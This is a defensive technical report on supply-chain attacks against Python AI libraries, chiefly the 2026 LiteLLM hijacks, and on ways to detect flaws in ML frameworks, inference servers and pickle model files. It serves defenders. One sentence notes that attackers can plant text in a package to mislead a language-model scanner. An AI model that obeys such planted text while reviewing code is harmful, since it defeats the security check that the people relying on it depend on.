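A hijacked release has a trusted library's real name and a slightly higher version number. No advisory covers it for the first few hours, so the reviewer has to judge the package by its contents. The reviewer has little time to do this, and how much depends on when the package's code first runs.

### When a package can run code

Python packages come in two forms. A source distribution holds the source code and a build script, which the installer runs to produce the finished library. A wheel is already built, and the installer mostly just unpacks it into site-packages, the folder where Python keeps installed libraries.

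| Moment | Code that runs | What keeps it from running |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Installation | The build script of a source distribution | Accepting only wheels |
| Interpreter start-up | Any start-up hook in site-packages | Never installing the package |
| Import | The top-level code of each module that a program loads | Never importing the package |
| Call | The body of the function that a program calls | Never calling that function |

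Start-up hooks are the least familiar of these. Whenever Python starts, it processes the .pth files in site-packages. These files normally list extra folders that contain libraries, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with "import". It also loads sitecustomize.py automatically at start-up. Testing and development tools use both features legitimately.

A malicious package with a start-up hook can do harm even if the application never imports it, because the hook runs when any Python program starts in the same environment, including an unrelated script or a code editor's helper process. Teams often overlook this when they barely use a package or receive it as a transitive dependency. Reachability analysis also misses the hook, because Python runs it before reaching any of the application's entry points.

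Park (2026), in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, tells victims of the LiteLLM attack to delete the malicious files before reinstalling the package with pip, because pip is itself a Python program and running it can set off the payload.

Not importing a package protects against some attacks. On 11 May 2026 the company Aikido Security discovered a campaign in which attackers had published malicious versions of over 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages. One was version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the library for using Mistral's models, and its payload ran on import. LiteLLM told its users that its gateway neither installs nor imports mistralai, though not importing it would have been enough to avoid this payload.

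### March 2026: a stolen publishing token

Attackers hijacked LiteLLM twice in 2026. The March attack began with Trivy, a tool many projects use to list components and scan for vulnerabilities. According to Akamai (2026), a criminal group called TeamPCP exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's GitHub repository to steal an access token, then used it three weeks later, on 19 March. The workflow had a trigger that can give a stranger's proposed change access to the project's secrets. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) advises avoiding that trigger and checking workflow files with zizmor, a static analyser that finds such mistakes.

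LiteLLM ran Trivy in its build pipeline, the automated steps that test and publish each release. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) identify three weaknesses in that pipeline. It didn't fix the version of Trivy, all its steps shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and the container registries, which any step could read. A reviewer could have found all three by reading the pipeline's configuration, without knowing that anyone had tampered with Trivy.

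The attackers used the stolen token to upload packages straight to PyPI, without changing LiteLLM's source repository. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* lists the upload times as 10:39 UTC on 24 March for version 1.82.7 and 10:52 for version 1.82.8. Both versions contained a credential stealer that looked for cloud keys, SSH keys and database passwords, encrypted them, and sent them to an address resembling LiteLLM's own. In 1.82.7, the attackers hid the stealer as encoded text in the gateway's server code, so it ran on import. In 1.82.8, they also added a start-up file. Comparing either package with the public source code would have exposed the change.

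Checking the wheel against its own file list would not have helped. Whoever builds a wheel also writes its list, and Snyk notes that the malicious start-up file was correctly listed in this one.

A bug in the attackers' code probably sped up the discovery. The start-up file launched another Python process, which ran the start-up file again, and so on. Trend Micro describes production systems failing with their processors at 100%. Callum McMahon of FutureSearch reported the attack to PyPI. According to Willison (2026), McMahon first had the AI model Claude examine a fresh download in an isolated container, and Claude confirmed that the download contained the malicious start-up file.

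Sources disagree about how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, and Willison cites an analysis by Daniel Hnyk that counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI reports more than 119,000 downloads in 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is more believable because PyPI received its first malware report 79 minutes after the upload and quarantined the package only after that.

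PyPI also estimated how many users were exposed by default. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, or roughly 258,000 times in 152 minutes. The malicious versions made up about 46% of that number, so nearly half of all installations were taking whatever version was newest. Hnyk found that 88% of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM also allowed the malicious versions, so a developer who had never heard of LiteLLM could have installed one. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, estimates that the attack may have affected more than 2,500 organisations. The official container image was not affected, because LiteLLM built it from pinned versions.

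### October 2026: the project's own pipeline

LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* lists isolated environments for tests and security scans, a separate repository for releases, signed container images, and PyPI's Trusted Publishing, which replaces a stored token with short-lived credentials. These changes fixed what went wrong in March, but by October the attackers had found a way to exploit the new pipeline.

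*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to 27 May, when someone at the company committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to an experimental platform for running coding agents. Staff noticed quickly, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. A secret scanner would have added little, since staff had already found the leak. Testing the old key afterwards to see whether it still worked would have helped.

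On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the platform and extract a GitHub token. The platform's agents needed a token to propose code changes, but this one belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation and gave full access to every repository. It also bypassed the extra login check that GitHub normally requires for sensitive actions. An inventory of tokens and their permissions would have shown that an experimental tool had the most powerful credential in the company.

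The attacker then added commits to side branches of internal repositories. The commits triggered workflows that collected any secrets they could access, including two engineers' GitHub tokens. Reviewers tend to focus on changes to the main branch, but a workflow can run from a side branch that nobody intends to merge. An alert for every new or edited workflow file on any branch could have caught this.

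Next the attacker tried to make the release repository fetch its code from a malicious copy of the project. The change needed an approval the attacker couldn't get, so they used the owner's token to switch off the repository's protections and pushed the change directly. This was the most conspicuous step in the attack. GitHub records changes to a repository's protections in an audit log, and an immediate alert could have stopped the release.

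LiteLLM normally required approval from a special account, tied to a physical device in the office, to publish a release. Earlier that week, it had relaxed the rule to get bug fixes out faster, so any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway, so relaxing it mostly made the attack less noticeable.

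Version 1.107.0 reached PyPI at 11:39:51 UTC on 21 October, about 4:40 a.m. in California, and the pipeline signed the container images as usual. The signatures were genuine, but a signature only verifies who built a package, not that its contents are harmless. The company learned of the attack shortly before 13:00 UTC, and the PyPI release was frozen by 13:23. The last malicious container images stayed up until 14:20 because staff first had to wake the people with access to that registry.

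The malware had two parts that both ran at start-up. One stole credentials, including logins for AI coding tools and the model providers' keys in the gateway's database. The other was a backdoor that checked in hourly and could download and run further code. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports about 49,000 downloads, based on figures from the security company Wiz. The number of infected machines is unknown, since mirrors and build caches also download packages. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud accounts to see which AI models they could use.

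In an earlier attack of this kind, in December 2024, attackers injected code into the automated build of Ultralytics, a popular computer-vision library, and the project's own pipeline published releases containing a cryptocurrency miner. The source repository looked clean then too. Days later the attackers used an old PyPI token that nobody had revoked to publish two more malicious versions. Large vendors are also targets. In November 2026 attackers hijacked releases of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents.

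| Defence | March | October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching versions to advisories | Useless until an advisory came out | The same |
| Never importing LiteLLM | Worked against 1.82.7 but not 1.82.8 | Failed |
| Installing a fixed, older version | Worked | Worked |
| Using the official container image | Worked | Failed for anyone who fetched it as "latest" |
| Checking the image's signature | LiteLLM did not sign images yet | Failed, because the signature was valid |
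| Comparing the package with the public source | Would have shown the change | Would have shown the change |

### Comparing a release with its source

For the comparison in the last row, the reviewer downloads the package without installing it and unpacks the wheel, which is an ordinary zip archive. The reviewer then hashes every file, does the same for the public source code of that version, and lists the files that differ or appear in only one of the two. This catches tampering during the build or upload, but not if the attacker also changed the public source.

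Singh (2026) made this kind of comparison for the October release in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*. All seven wheels contained three files missing from the public repository. The source distribution, which is supposed to contain the code used to build the wheels, also lacked those files. Its only suspicious change was an extra line in the build configuration that made the build tool copy a folder into the wheel. A reviewer should therefore inspect the exact wheel that the installer will use. Testing the two release candidates would not have revealed the malicious code either, because both were clean.

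Clean releases can also differ from their source. Singh found that the repository's tag for version 1.107.0 pointed to a commit whose configuration gave the version as 1.108.0. The source distribution matched a later commit, apart from the malicious changes and small edits to four other files. The clean 1.106.2 release had the same four edits, so a tool that flagged every mismatch would have flagged it too.

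Comparing a release with the previous one is a good way to cut this noise, because a project's harmless oddities tend to repeat from version to version. In October the comparison would have shown the reviewer three new files at the top level of site-packages, two of them start-up hooks. But a big update can change thousands of lines, so the reviewer should begin with new start-up files, build settings, dependencies and compiled files.

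Compiled files are harder to check because a reviewer cannot compare machine code with source code line by line. Someone has to rebuild the file from source and compare it with the published one, which works only if the build gives the same output each time. Many AI libraries don't build that consistently, and their maintainers should at least explain any new compiled file.

After it was attacked in March, LiteLLM compared its earlier releases with the matching Git commits and published the hashes of those that passed. That gave users a version to return to. Ideally, projects would do this for every release before publishing it.

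### Suspicious code and suspicious names

A reviewer with no clean version for comparison can still look for typical signs of malware. Start-up files are the easiest to check, since most packages don't need them. The insurer can keep an allowlist of the few start-up files that its development tools install and investigate any others. It should look for these files with an ordinary file search, because starting Python to run a search script would run the code in them before the script could find them.

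Obfuscation, or deliberately making code hard to read, is another strong sign of a malicious package. All three malicious LiteLLM releases contained a long block of encoded text that the program decoded and executed. Harmless packages also contain encoded data, such as icons or test files, but they seldom run it as code.

Access to credentials and the network is weaker evidence of malicious code in a gateway such as LiteLLM, which has to read API keys and send requests. A rule that flags both will flag every version. Changes in behavior are more informative. If the gateway starts reading browser passwords or contacts a domain it never used before, the reviewer should find out why. In October, the stolen data went to a look-alike domain registered only eight days before the attack.

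Most malware on PyPI comes in new packages, often with names one or two letters away from a popular package's name, and a tool can measure that difference automatically. Malware is harder to detect when it has the same name as a package in another index, as in the PyTorch attack of December 2022. PyTorch kept a dependency called torchtriton in its own package index, and an attacker registered the same name on PyPI. The installer gave priority to the PyPI copy, so people who installed the nightly version between 25 and 30 December received a compiled program that collected SSH keys and other files. The program ran only if they imported the library. A record of which index each package must come from, or of its expected hash, would have exposed the swap, but a spelling check would have missed it because the names were identical.

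Coding assistants sometimes invent package names that a human would not have typed by mistake. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, generated 576,000 code samples with 16 language models and checked whether the recommended packages existed. On average, the share of invented names was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open models. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of those names appeared in all ten repetitions. An attacker can therefore predict which names are worth registering. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones probably invent fewer names. But agents now install packages without asking anyone, so each invented name is more likely to lead to an installation.

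Checking that a suggested package exists gives no protection once an attacker has registered it. The insurer's reviewer should look at how old the package is, who publishes it, and whether the project it claims to come from links back to it. An agent should be able to install only packages the team has already approved.

### How well the scanners work

Automated scanners look for these signs in every new package, but older scanners raised too many false alarms. Vu, Newman and Meyers (2023), in *Bad Snakes*, interviewed PyPI's administrators and tested three scanners. The administrators considered a false positive rate of 0.1% too high. The scanners' rates ranged from 15% to 97%, and with rules strict enough to fix this, the scanners caught too little malware to be useful. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, so even a 15% rate would mean more than 100 false alarms daily, not counting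 new versions of existing projects.

Language models do much better. Zahan, Burckhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect npm Malicious Packages*, tested GPT-4 on 5,115 JavaScript packages, 2,180 of which were malicious. Of the packages it flagged, 99% were malicious (its precision), and its F1 score, which combines precision with the detection rate, was 97%. These figures imply that it caught about 95% of the malicious packages and wrongly flagged about 0.7% of the harmless ones. Running a conventional static analyser first cut the number of files the model had to read by 78%.

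GPT-4's 99% precision would not hold on a real registry, where malicious packages are much rarer than the 43% in the test set. Sejfia and Schäfer (2022), in *Practical Automated Detection of Malicious npm Packages*, scanned 96,287 package versions from a single week and found 95 that were malicious and previously unknown, or about one in 1,000. At that rate, roughly one in every eight or nine of GPT-4's alerts would be correct. Today's models are far stronger and very likely make fewer mistakes, although an attacker can now also put text in a package to mislead the model that reads it. It is also less clear how well these figures apply to hijacked packages, which may contain only a few malicious lines among thousands of legitimate ones.

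PyPI relies on outside researchers to run scanners and sort through the results. Reports from its most trusted researchers can trigger a quarantine before an administrator acts. In March this system caught a malicious release of another library, telnyx, but the quarantine came 3 hours and 42 minutes after the upload.

The insurer can use a scanner that would produce too many false alarms for PyPI, because it has far fewer packages to check. If 20 of its packages change in a week, a scanner with a 15% false positive rate produces about three false alarms, which one person can check in an afternoon.

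### Pinning, waiting and patching

None of these checks helps if the installer fetches a new release before anyone has looked at it. The simplest remedy is to pin every package to an exact version, which was enough to avoid both LiteLLM attacks because they used new version numbers. Hash pinning also records each file's hash and makes the installer reject any file that doesn't match. This protects against a file swapped on a mirror or a package with the same name from another index, as in the torchtriton case. Many teams pin packages with pip freeze, but PyPI warns that it records only names and versions, not hashes.

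A matching hash shows that a file has not changed since the hash was recorded, but the file may already have been malicious then. A team that updated its lock file at noon on 21 October would have pinned the malicious LiteLLM release and reinstalled it from any cache that still had a copy.

A waiting period guards against new malicious releases by blocking packages that are only a few days old. PyPI's example is three days, and both pip and uv, a newer installer, support the setting. The malicious LiteLLM releases stayed on PyPI for under three hours, so even a one-day wait would have blocked them. Torchtriton was available for about five days and could have got past a three-day wait.

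An attack can be noticed even if everybody waits, because scanners examine packages whether or not anyone installs them. In October, the first report came from researchers at the security company Upwind. Reports from users still matter, though. Users with failing machines were the most visible victims of the March attack, and PyPI received 13 reports from users. A more serious weakness is that a payload could stay inactive until the waiting period is over. Waiting protects users only if someone finds the malicious code during that period.

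A waiting period can also delay urgent fixes. If attackers move as fast as they did with LiteLLM's SQL injection flaw, and the fix comes out at the same time as its advisory, a strict three-day wait leaves the system exposed for about 36 hours after the attacks begin. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose upgrades automatically, therefore skip the waiting period for security updates by default. The insurer can do the same, but someone should compare each urgent release with the previous one before installing it.

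Pins cause the same trouble over a longer period. After the March attack, LiteLLM sensibly told users to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier until it had verified a later release. But the SQL injection flaw affected every version from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, so a user who followed the advice and then forgot about the pin avoided the malicious packages but remained exposed to the April attacks. In October LiteLLM recommended version 1.106.2, with another vulnerability disclosure already planned for six days later. The insurer should therefore give every emergency pin an expiry date and a named person responsible for it.

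## Finding unknown vulnerabilities in machine-learning frameworks

A library can pass every check described so far and still contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. No advisory lists it, and comparing the package with its source doesn't reveal it, because the mistake is in the source too. Finding it requires analysing the code itself, which is easier for someone who knows which mistakes are common. A company like the insurer won't analyse all of PyTorch, but it can analyse its own few hundred lines and the places where outside data enters the system.

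### The flaws that recur

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) counts the types of weakness listed in 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mention language-model software.

| Weakness | Count | Per 100 advisories | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code injection | 24 | 8.1 | The program runs outside text as code |
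| Unsafe deserialization | 22 | 7.5 | Rebuilding a saved object runs code hidden in it |
| Command injection | 22 under a general label, 19 under a narrower one | 7.5 and 6.4 | Outside text becomes part of a system command |
| Cross-site scripting | 19 | 6.4 | A web page runs a stranger's script in another user's browser |
| Path traversal | 18 | 6.1 | A file name leads outside the intended folder |
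| Slow text patterns | 14 | 4.7 | One crafted input keeps the processor busy |
| SQL injection | 11 | 3.7 | Outside text changes a database query |

These are old mistakes, and Shifat and colleagues found no new kind of coding flaw specific to language models. The counts are only a rough guide because one advisory can list several weaknesses, and 35 of the 295 advisories were for packages unrelated to language models that matched the keyword search.

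*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) also found that most flaws in this software resemble those in conventional software. The exceptions are flaws in which the model is part of the attack, for example because the application runs code that the model wrote. Injection and execution weaknesses made up 65.9% of these exceptions.

Memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it has reserved, are missing from the ten most frequent types. They can crash the program or let an attacker take it over. Ordinary Python code can't make them, but C++ and GPU code can. Their absence from the list is probably due more to the sample than to the software. Of the advisories, 162 concerned Python packages and 96 concerned JavaScript packages, whereas people usually get C++ programs such as llama.cpp, a popular program for running GGUF models, from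 somewhere else.

### Following untrusted data through a program

Data-flow analysis looks for routes by which untrusted data can reach a dangerous operation. The analyser works from lists of sources, sinks and sanitisers. Sources are places where untrusted data enters the program, such as a web request. Sinks are operations that bad data can make harmful, such as opening a file or running a command. Sanitisers are checks or conversions that make the data safe for a particular sink.

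Suppose the insurer has fine-tuned several models, and a web form lets the user choose one:

```python
MODELS = Path("/srv/models")

def answer(request):
    name = request.args["model"]
    path = MODELS / name
    model = load_model(path)
    return model.reply(request.args["question"])
```

The analyser goes through the function line by line and keeps a set of tainted variables, meaning those that untrusted data may have influenced. The first line reads from the web request, a source, so *name* becomes tainted. The next line builds *path* from *name*, so *path* is tainted too. The third passes *path* to the loading function, which is on the list of sinks. The data doesn't pass through a sanitiser between the source and the sink, so the analyser reports a flaw and prints the route. The user's question is also untrusted, but the analyser doesn't report it because this rule concerns only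 file paths.

For a statement *s*, the calculation is

OUT(*s*) = (IN(*s*) − CLEAN(*s*)) ∪ NEW(*s*).

IN and OUT are the sets of tainted variables before and after the statement. CLEAN contains the variables that the statement sanitises or overwrites with safe data, and NEW contains those it fills from a source or a tainted variable. Where two branches meet, IN is the union of their OUT sets. In a loop, the analyser repeats the calculation until the sets stop growing, which they must do because the program has finitely many variables.

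The flaw in the example is path traversal. The developer expected a plain file name, but two dots in a path mean the parent folder, and if the user supplies a complete path, Python ignores /srv/models. The user can therefore point the loader at any file the server can read. The flaw is much more serious if the loader also accepts pickle files. The insurer's customers can upload photos, so an attacker could upload a malicious pickle file disguised as a photo and then ask the server to load it as a model.

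The repair takes the path out of the user's hands:

```python
AVAILABLE = {
    "claims": MODELS / "claims.safetensors",
    "letters": MODELS / "letters.safetensors",
}

def answer(request):
    name = request.args["model"]
    if name not in AVAILABLE:
        return error("Unknown model")
    model = load_model(AVAILABLE[name])
    return model.reply(request.args["question"])
```

The user's text now only selects an entry from a table that the developer wrote. Some analysers will still flag the lookup because it uses a tainted variable, and the reviewer can dismiss that warning. If there are too many models to list, the program can work out the full path, following any links, and check that it is inside the models folder. It must compare whole folder names, not just the starting characters, since "/srv/models-old" also starts with "/srv/models".

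The result depends on how accurate and complete the three lists are. If someone lists a faulty check as a sanitiser, the analyser won't report any unsafe data flow that passes through it. Ready-made rules also tend to focus on web requests, so for AI software the reviewer should add model files, their configuration and messages from other machines to the list of sources.

### One flaw in several inference servers

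A missing source of this kind explains a flaw that spread through much of the industry. An inference server runs a model and answers requests. Large models run as several processes, often on several machines, and many servers pass messages between these processes with the ZeroMQ library. Its Python version has a convenience function, recv_pyobj, that receives a message and immediately unpickles it, so the source and the sink are in the same call.

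Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* recounts how researchers examining Meta's Llama Stack in 2024 noticed that it used this function on a network connection that required no login, so anyone who could connect could run code on the server. The researchers then looked at other inference servers and found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied it, sometimes whole files at a time. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Max Server had borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang.

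| Server | Identifier and date | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050, October 2024 | Replaced pickle with JSON, a text format for plain data |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165, May 2025 | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default |
| TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254, May 2025 | Added a check that the sender knows a secret key |
| Max Server | CVE-2025-60455, June 2025 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a compact data format |
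| SGLang | None | Incomplete fixes |
| Sarathi-Serve, a Microsoft research project | None | Not fixed |

The last two rows describe the situation in November 2025, when The Hacker News covered the findings in *Researchers find serious AI bugs* (2025). The fixes differ in strength. Switching to JSON or msgpack removes the dangerous operation. NVIDIA's fix keeps pickle but rejects unauthenticated messages, so it fails if the key leaks. vLLM's new default doesn't protect teams that deliberately run the old engine.

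Copied source code, like the compiled libraries copied into Python packages, doesn't show up in a bill of materials, so an advisory for vLLM won't produce an alert for SGLang. When one server has a flaw like this, the reviewer should search the source code of the others for the same function call, which takes minutes. The reviewer can also search for comments such as "adapted from" to find where the code came from.

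Oligo Security also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some clearly on production inference servers, but it didn't say how many used pickle. The company sells software that detects such attacks, but its advice to keep these connections on an internal network is sound.

### Flaws in the code that reads model files

Model files are the other source that standard rules tend to leave out. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) searched the CVE records for flaws in the neural-network frameworks Keras and PyTorch that a malicious model could exploit. Seven of the eight it found were in Keras, and all seven take effect while the model loads.

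A Keras model file includes a configuration that names the Python classes and functions needed to rebuild the network. In CVE-2025-1550, the loader imported and called functions an attacker had named there, even in "safe mode", the setting that is supposed to stop a model from running code. Keras 3.9 fixed this by accepting functions only from Keras's own family of packages. Allowing whole packages was too broad. Researchers at the security company JFrog examined the fix and found that some of Keras's own functions could do harm. Keras 3.11 fixed this second vulnerability, CVE-2025-8747.

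In llama.cpp, the typical flaw is a memory error. One example, CVE-2025-49847, was in the code that handles a GGUF model's vocabulary. Before copying a token into a reserved block of memory, the program checked whether the token was too long to fit. But it first converted the length to a smaller type of number that can be negative, so a length of 3,000,000,000 became −1,294,967,296 and passed the check. The program then copied the token at its full length and overwrote the memory after the block. The maintainers fixed this in build b5662, in June 2025. An analyser that treats any length check as a sanitiser would have missed the flaw.

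### Why frameworks are hard to analyse

The boundary between PyTorch's Python code and its compiled code, where call graphs stop, also makes flaws hard to find. *Rise From The Ashes* (2026) explains that the two layers exchange tensors, arrays of numbers that also carry a shape, a number type and a device. For speed, the compiled layer may rely on the Python layer to have checked the tensors. An analyser that reads only the Python code can detect a missing check but not the dangerous operation that follows. One that reads only the C++ code can detect the operation but can't determine whether the caller made the check.

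The two layers are hard to join because the connection between them often doesn't exist until the program runs. The framework registers each operator (a basic operation such as matrix multiplication) in a table as its libraries load, and Python calls then go through that table.

Tensor shapes cause the most trouble. A matrix is stored as one long row of numbers, and the program finds the element in row *i* and column *j* at position

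*i* · *s*₁ + *j* · *s*₂,

where the strides *s*₁ and *s*₂ give the distance between neighbouring rows and columns. The access is safe only if the position is at least 0 and smaller than the number of stored elements. An analyser has to prove this for every shape that could arrive, and the shape may come from a user's request or a model file. Even calculating the size can fail. A matrix with 65,536 rows and 65,536 columns has 2³² elements, one more than an unsigned 32-bit number can hold, so the stored count wraps round to zero. The program might then reserve no memory for four billion numbers.

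Language models can read both layers and work out what each assumes about the other. PHOENIX, the tool in *Rise From The Ashes*, uses a language model for static analysis. Maintainers confirmed 26 of the 31 bugs it reported, and PyTorch merged 20 of the researchers' patches. The fuzzers that the researchers ran for comparison missed 30 of the bugs PHOENIX found.

### What fuzzing adds

Fuzzing is a form of dynamic analysis that feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and monitors it for failures. Because the program actually runs, fuzzing doesn't require an analysis of how Python reaches the GPU. Each crash comes with the input that caused it, so most findings are easy to confirm. The weakness is coverage, since a fuzzer can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs.

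Many memory errors don't cause a crash, and the program reads a neighbouring number and carries on with a wrong result. Fuzzing therefore works better with a memory checker, which stops the program the first time it accesses memory outside the reserved area. *GPU-Fuzz* (2026) describes a fuzzer that varies the parameters of single operators, concentrating on boundary cases, instead of generating whole models. The fuzzer found 13 unknown bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle, most of them silent memory errors.

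Running the same calculation in two ways and comparing the answers can also catch silent failures. *May the Feedback Be with You!* (2025) reports one such failure in PyTorch, CVE-2025-46148. PyTorch's compiler merged several operations into one and treated a value as always positive when it could be zero, so the compiled model gave wrong results. The developers gave the bug top priority and fixed it at once.

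Inference servers need different tests because they handle many users' requests together and reuse stored results between them. A request that is harmless alone might fail or affect another user's answer if it arrives at the wrong moment. GRIEF, the fuzzer in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026), tests vLLM and SGLang for such failures. Testing other servers, or models spread over several machines, may require extra adapters.

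Fuzzers are weakest on logic bugs, where the program runs normally but breaks a rule that its developers assumed would hold. One example is the LiteLLM flaw that let ordinary users make themselves administrators. It caused no crash or memory error, so a fuzzer would need an explicit check that users cannot promote themselves.

### What AI models have changed

Language models can often work out such rules from the code and its documentation. In an Anthropic project, a Claude agent read the functions of over 100 popular Python packages, along with their descriptions and existing tests, and looked for behaviour that contradicted them. One bug it found was in a random-number function in NumPy, the numerical library that most AI software in Python uses. The agent's proposed fix was wrong. People traced the error to an unstable calculation and wrote the fix that NumPy accepted.

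That agent used models from 2025. By December 2026, Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) had compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest worked best. This is encouraging for small teams, which can ask a model to review their code without first building special tools.

The best-known evidence concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026 so they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a vulnerability from exploiting it, which means turning it into a working attack. On a combination of about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploitation, the model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Anthropic reports that the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 found vulnerabilities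 in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is harder to interpret. At 21 large organisations, disclosures of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so some of the increase must come from more searching. Epoch AI points out that older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

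Curl is an unusually hard test because other AI scanners had already checked it. Few AI frameworks have been checked as closely, so a strong model will probably find more flaws in them. Mythos Preview's clearest advantage in finding flaws is that it raises fewer false alarms, partly because it can confirm a flaw by building an exploit. For a team with one reviewer, that may matter more than a longer list of suspected flaws. Attackers can also use such models, which shortens the time between a flaw's discovery and its first use.

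### Proving that a library cannot crash

Searching for flaws can't show that none remain. Formal verification can rule out violations of a precisely stated property, because it proves mathematically that the property holds for every input. This used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude, in work with the company Theorem, had produced proofs for 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks.

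The project started from fuzz tests in OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing project for open-source software. Each test is a small program that passes an input to some of a library's functions. The researchers turned the expected outcome of each test into a mathematical statement about the compiled program. Claude wrote the proof, and the proof checker Rocq verified it. Rocq rejects faulty proofs, so users don't have to trust Claude, but they do have to trust the statement and the model of the computer it relies on.

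EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that, for any input under 64 MB, each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check the developers wrote into the code). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) lists some of the exclusions.

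| The proofs cover | They leave out |
| --- | --- |
| 239 test programs built from 123 libraries | Any function that those programs never call |
| Every input under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Machine code for RISC-V processors | Builds for other processors |
| Programs with one thread and all libraries built in | Several threads; libraries that load at run time |
| Crashes, memory errors and failed assertions | Wrong results that no assertion checks |
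| A modelled Linux with a fixed amount of memory | Hardware faults and differences between the model and a real machine |

Most of the insurer's system falls in the right-hand column. Its servers probably have x86 processors, PyTorch uses many threads and a GPU, and a model with seven billion 16-bit weights takes up 14 GB, over 200 times the limit. The proofs are still useful evidence about the smaller libraries the system depends on. In the same work, Claude also found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat (CVE-2026-56132). The insurer benefits from these fixes as soon as it installs the updated versions.

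Some of the limits are already easing. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof that covers an entire x86 program running on Linux. In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) went beyond crashes and proved security properties of the Signal messenger's encryption library in its Arm machine code. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust.

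Reviewers should look for mistakes in those trusted lines. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzzing a version of the compression library zlib that had been proved correct in the proof language Lean. According to a jmason.ie post of the same title (2026), 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the application's own code but exposed two bugs outside what the proofs covered. One was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs.

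## Scanning pickle model files before they are loaded

Maintainers could fix the flaws in Keras and llama.cpp, but no update will remove the danger of malicious pickle files, because they use the format as its designers intended. The reviewer therefore has to judge each file before anyone loads it, or load it in a way that limits what it can do.

Pickle files are still hard to avoid. Kellas and colleagues counted 4,553 popular Hugging Face repositories that offered no other format, and people downloaded these more than 400 million times a month. The best-known open language models now come as safetensors or GGUF, but people who fine-tune them sometimes add a pickle file that records their training settings, so the insurer could easily download a pickle along with safe weights.

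### The pickle machine

The virtual machine that runs a pickle carries out one instruction at a time and keeps intermediate results on a stack, a pile of items that it mostly adds to and removes from at the top. Most of its 68 instructions build ordinary data, such as numbers, text and lists. A few import a Python function or class by name, and a few others call it. When the machine reaches the STOP instruction, it returns the item on top of the stack as the finished object.

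The short pickle below holds a dictionary that records a network's number of layers as 12. Python's pickletools module can list a pickle's instructions without running them. The table leaves out some bookkeeping instructions that don't affect the result.

| Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards (top item last) | What a scanner looks at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PROTO 2 | Notes the version of the format | Empty | Nothing |
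| GLOBAL collections OrderedDict | Imports the class OrderedDict from the collections library | OrderedDict | **The imported name** |
| EMPTY_TUPLE | Adds an empty set of arguments | OrderedDict, | The arguments, in more thorough tools |
| REDUCE | Removes both items, calls OrderedDict without arguments and adds the result | Empty dictionary | **The call** |
| BINUNICODE "layers" | Adds a piece of text | Empty dictionary, "layers" | Usually nothing, unless a call uses the text |
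| BININT1 12 | Adds a number | Empty dictionary, "layers", 12 | Nothing |
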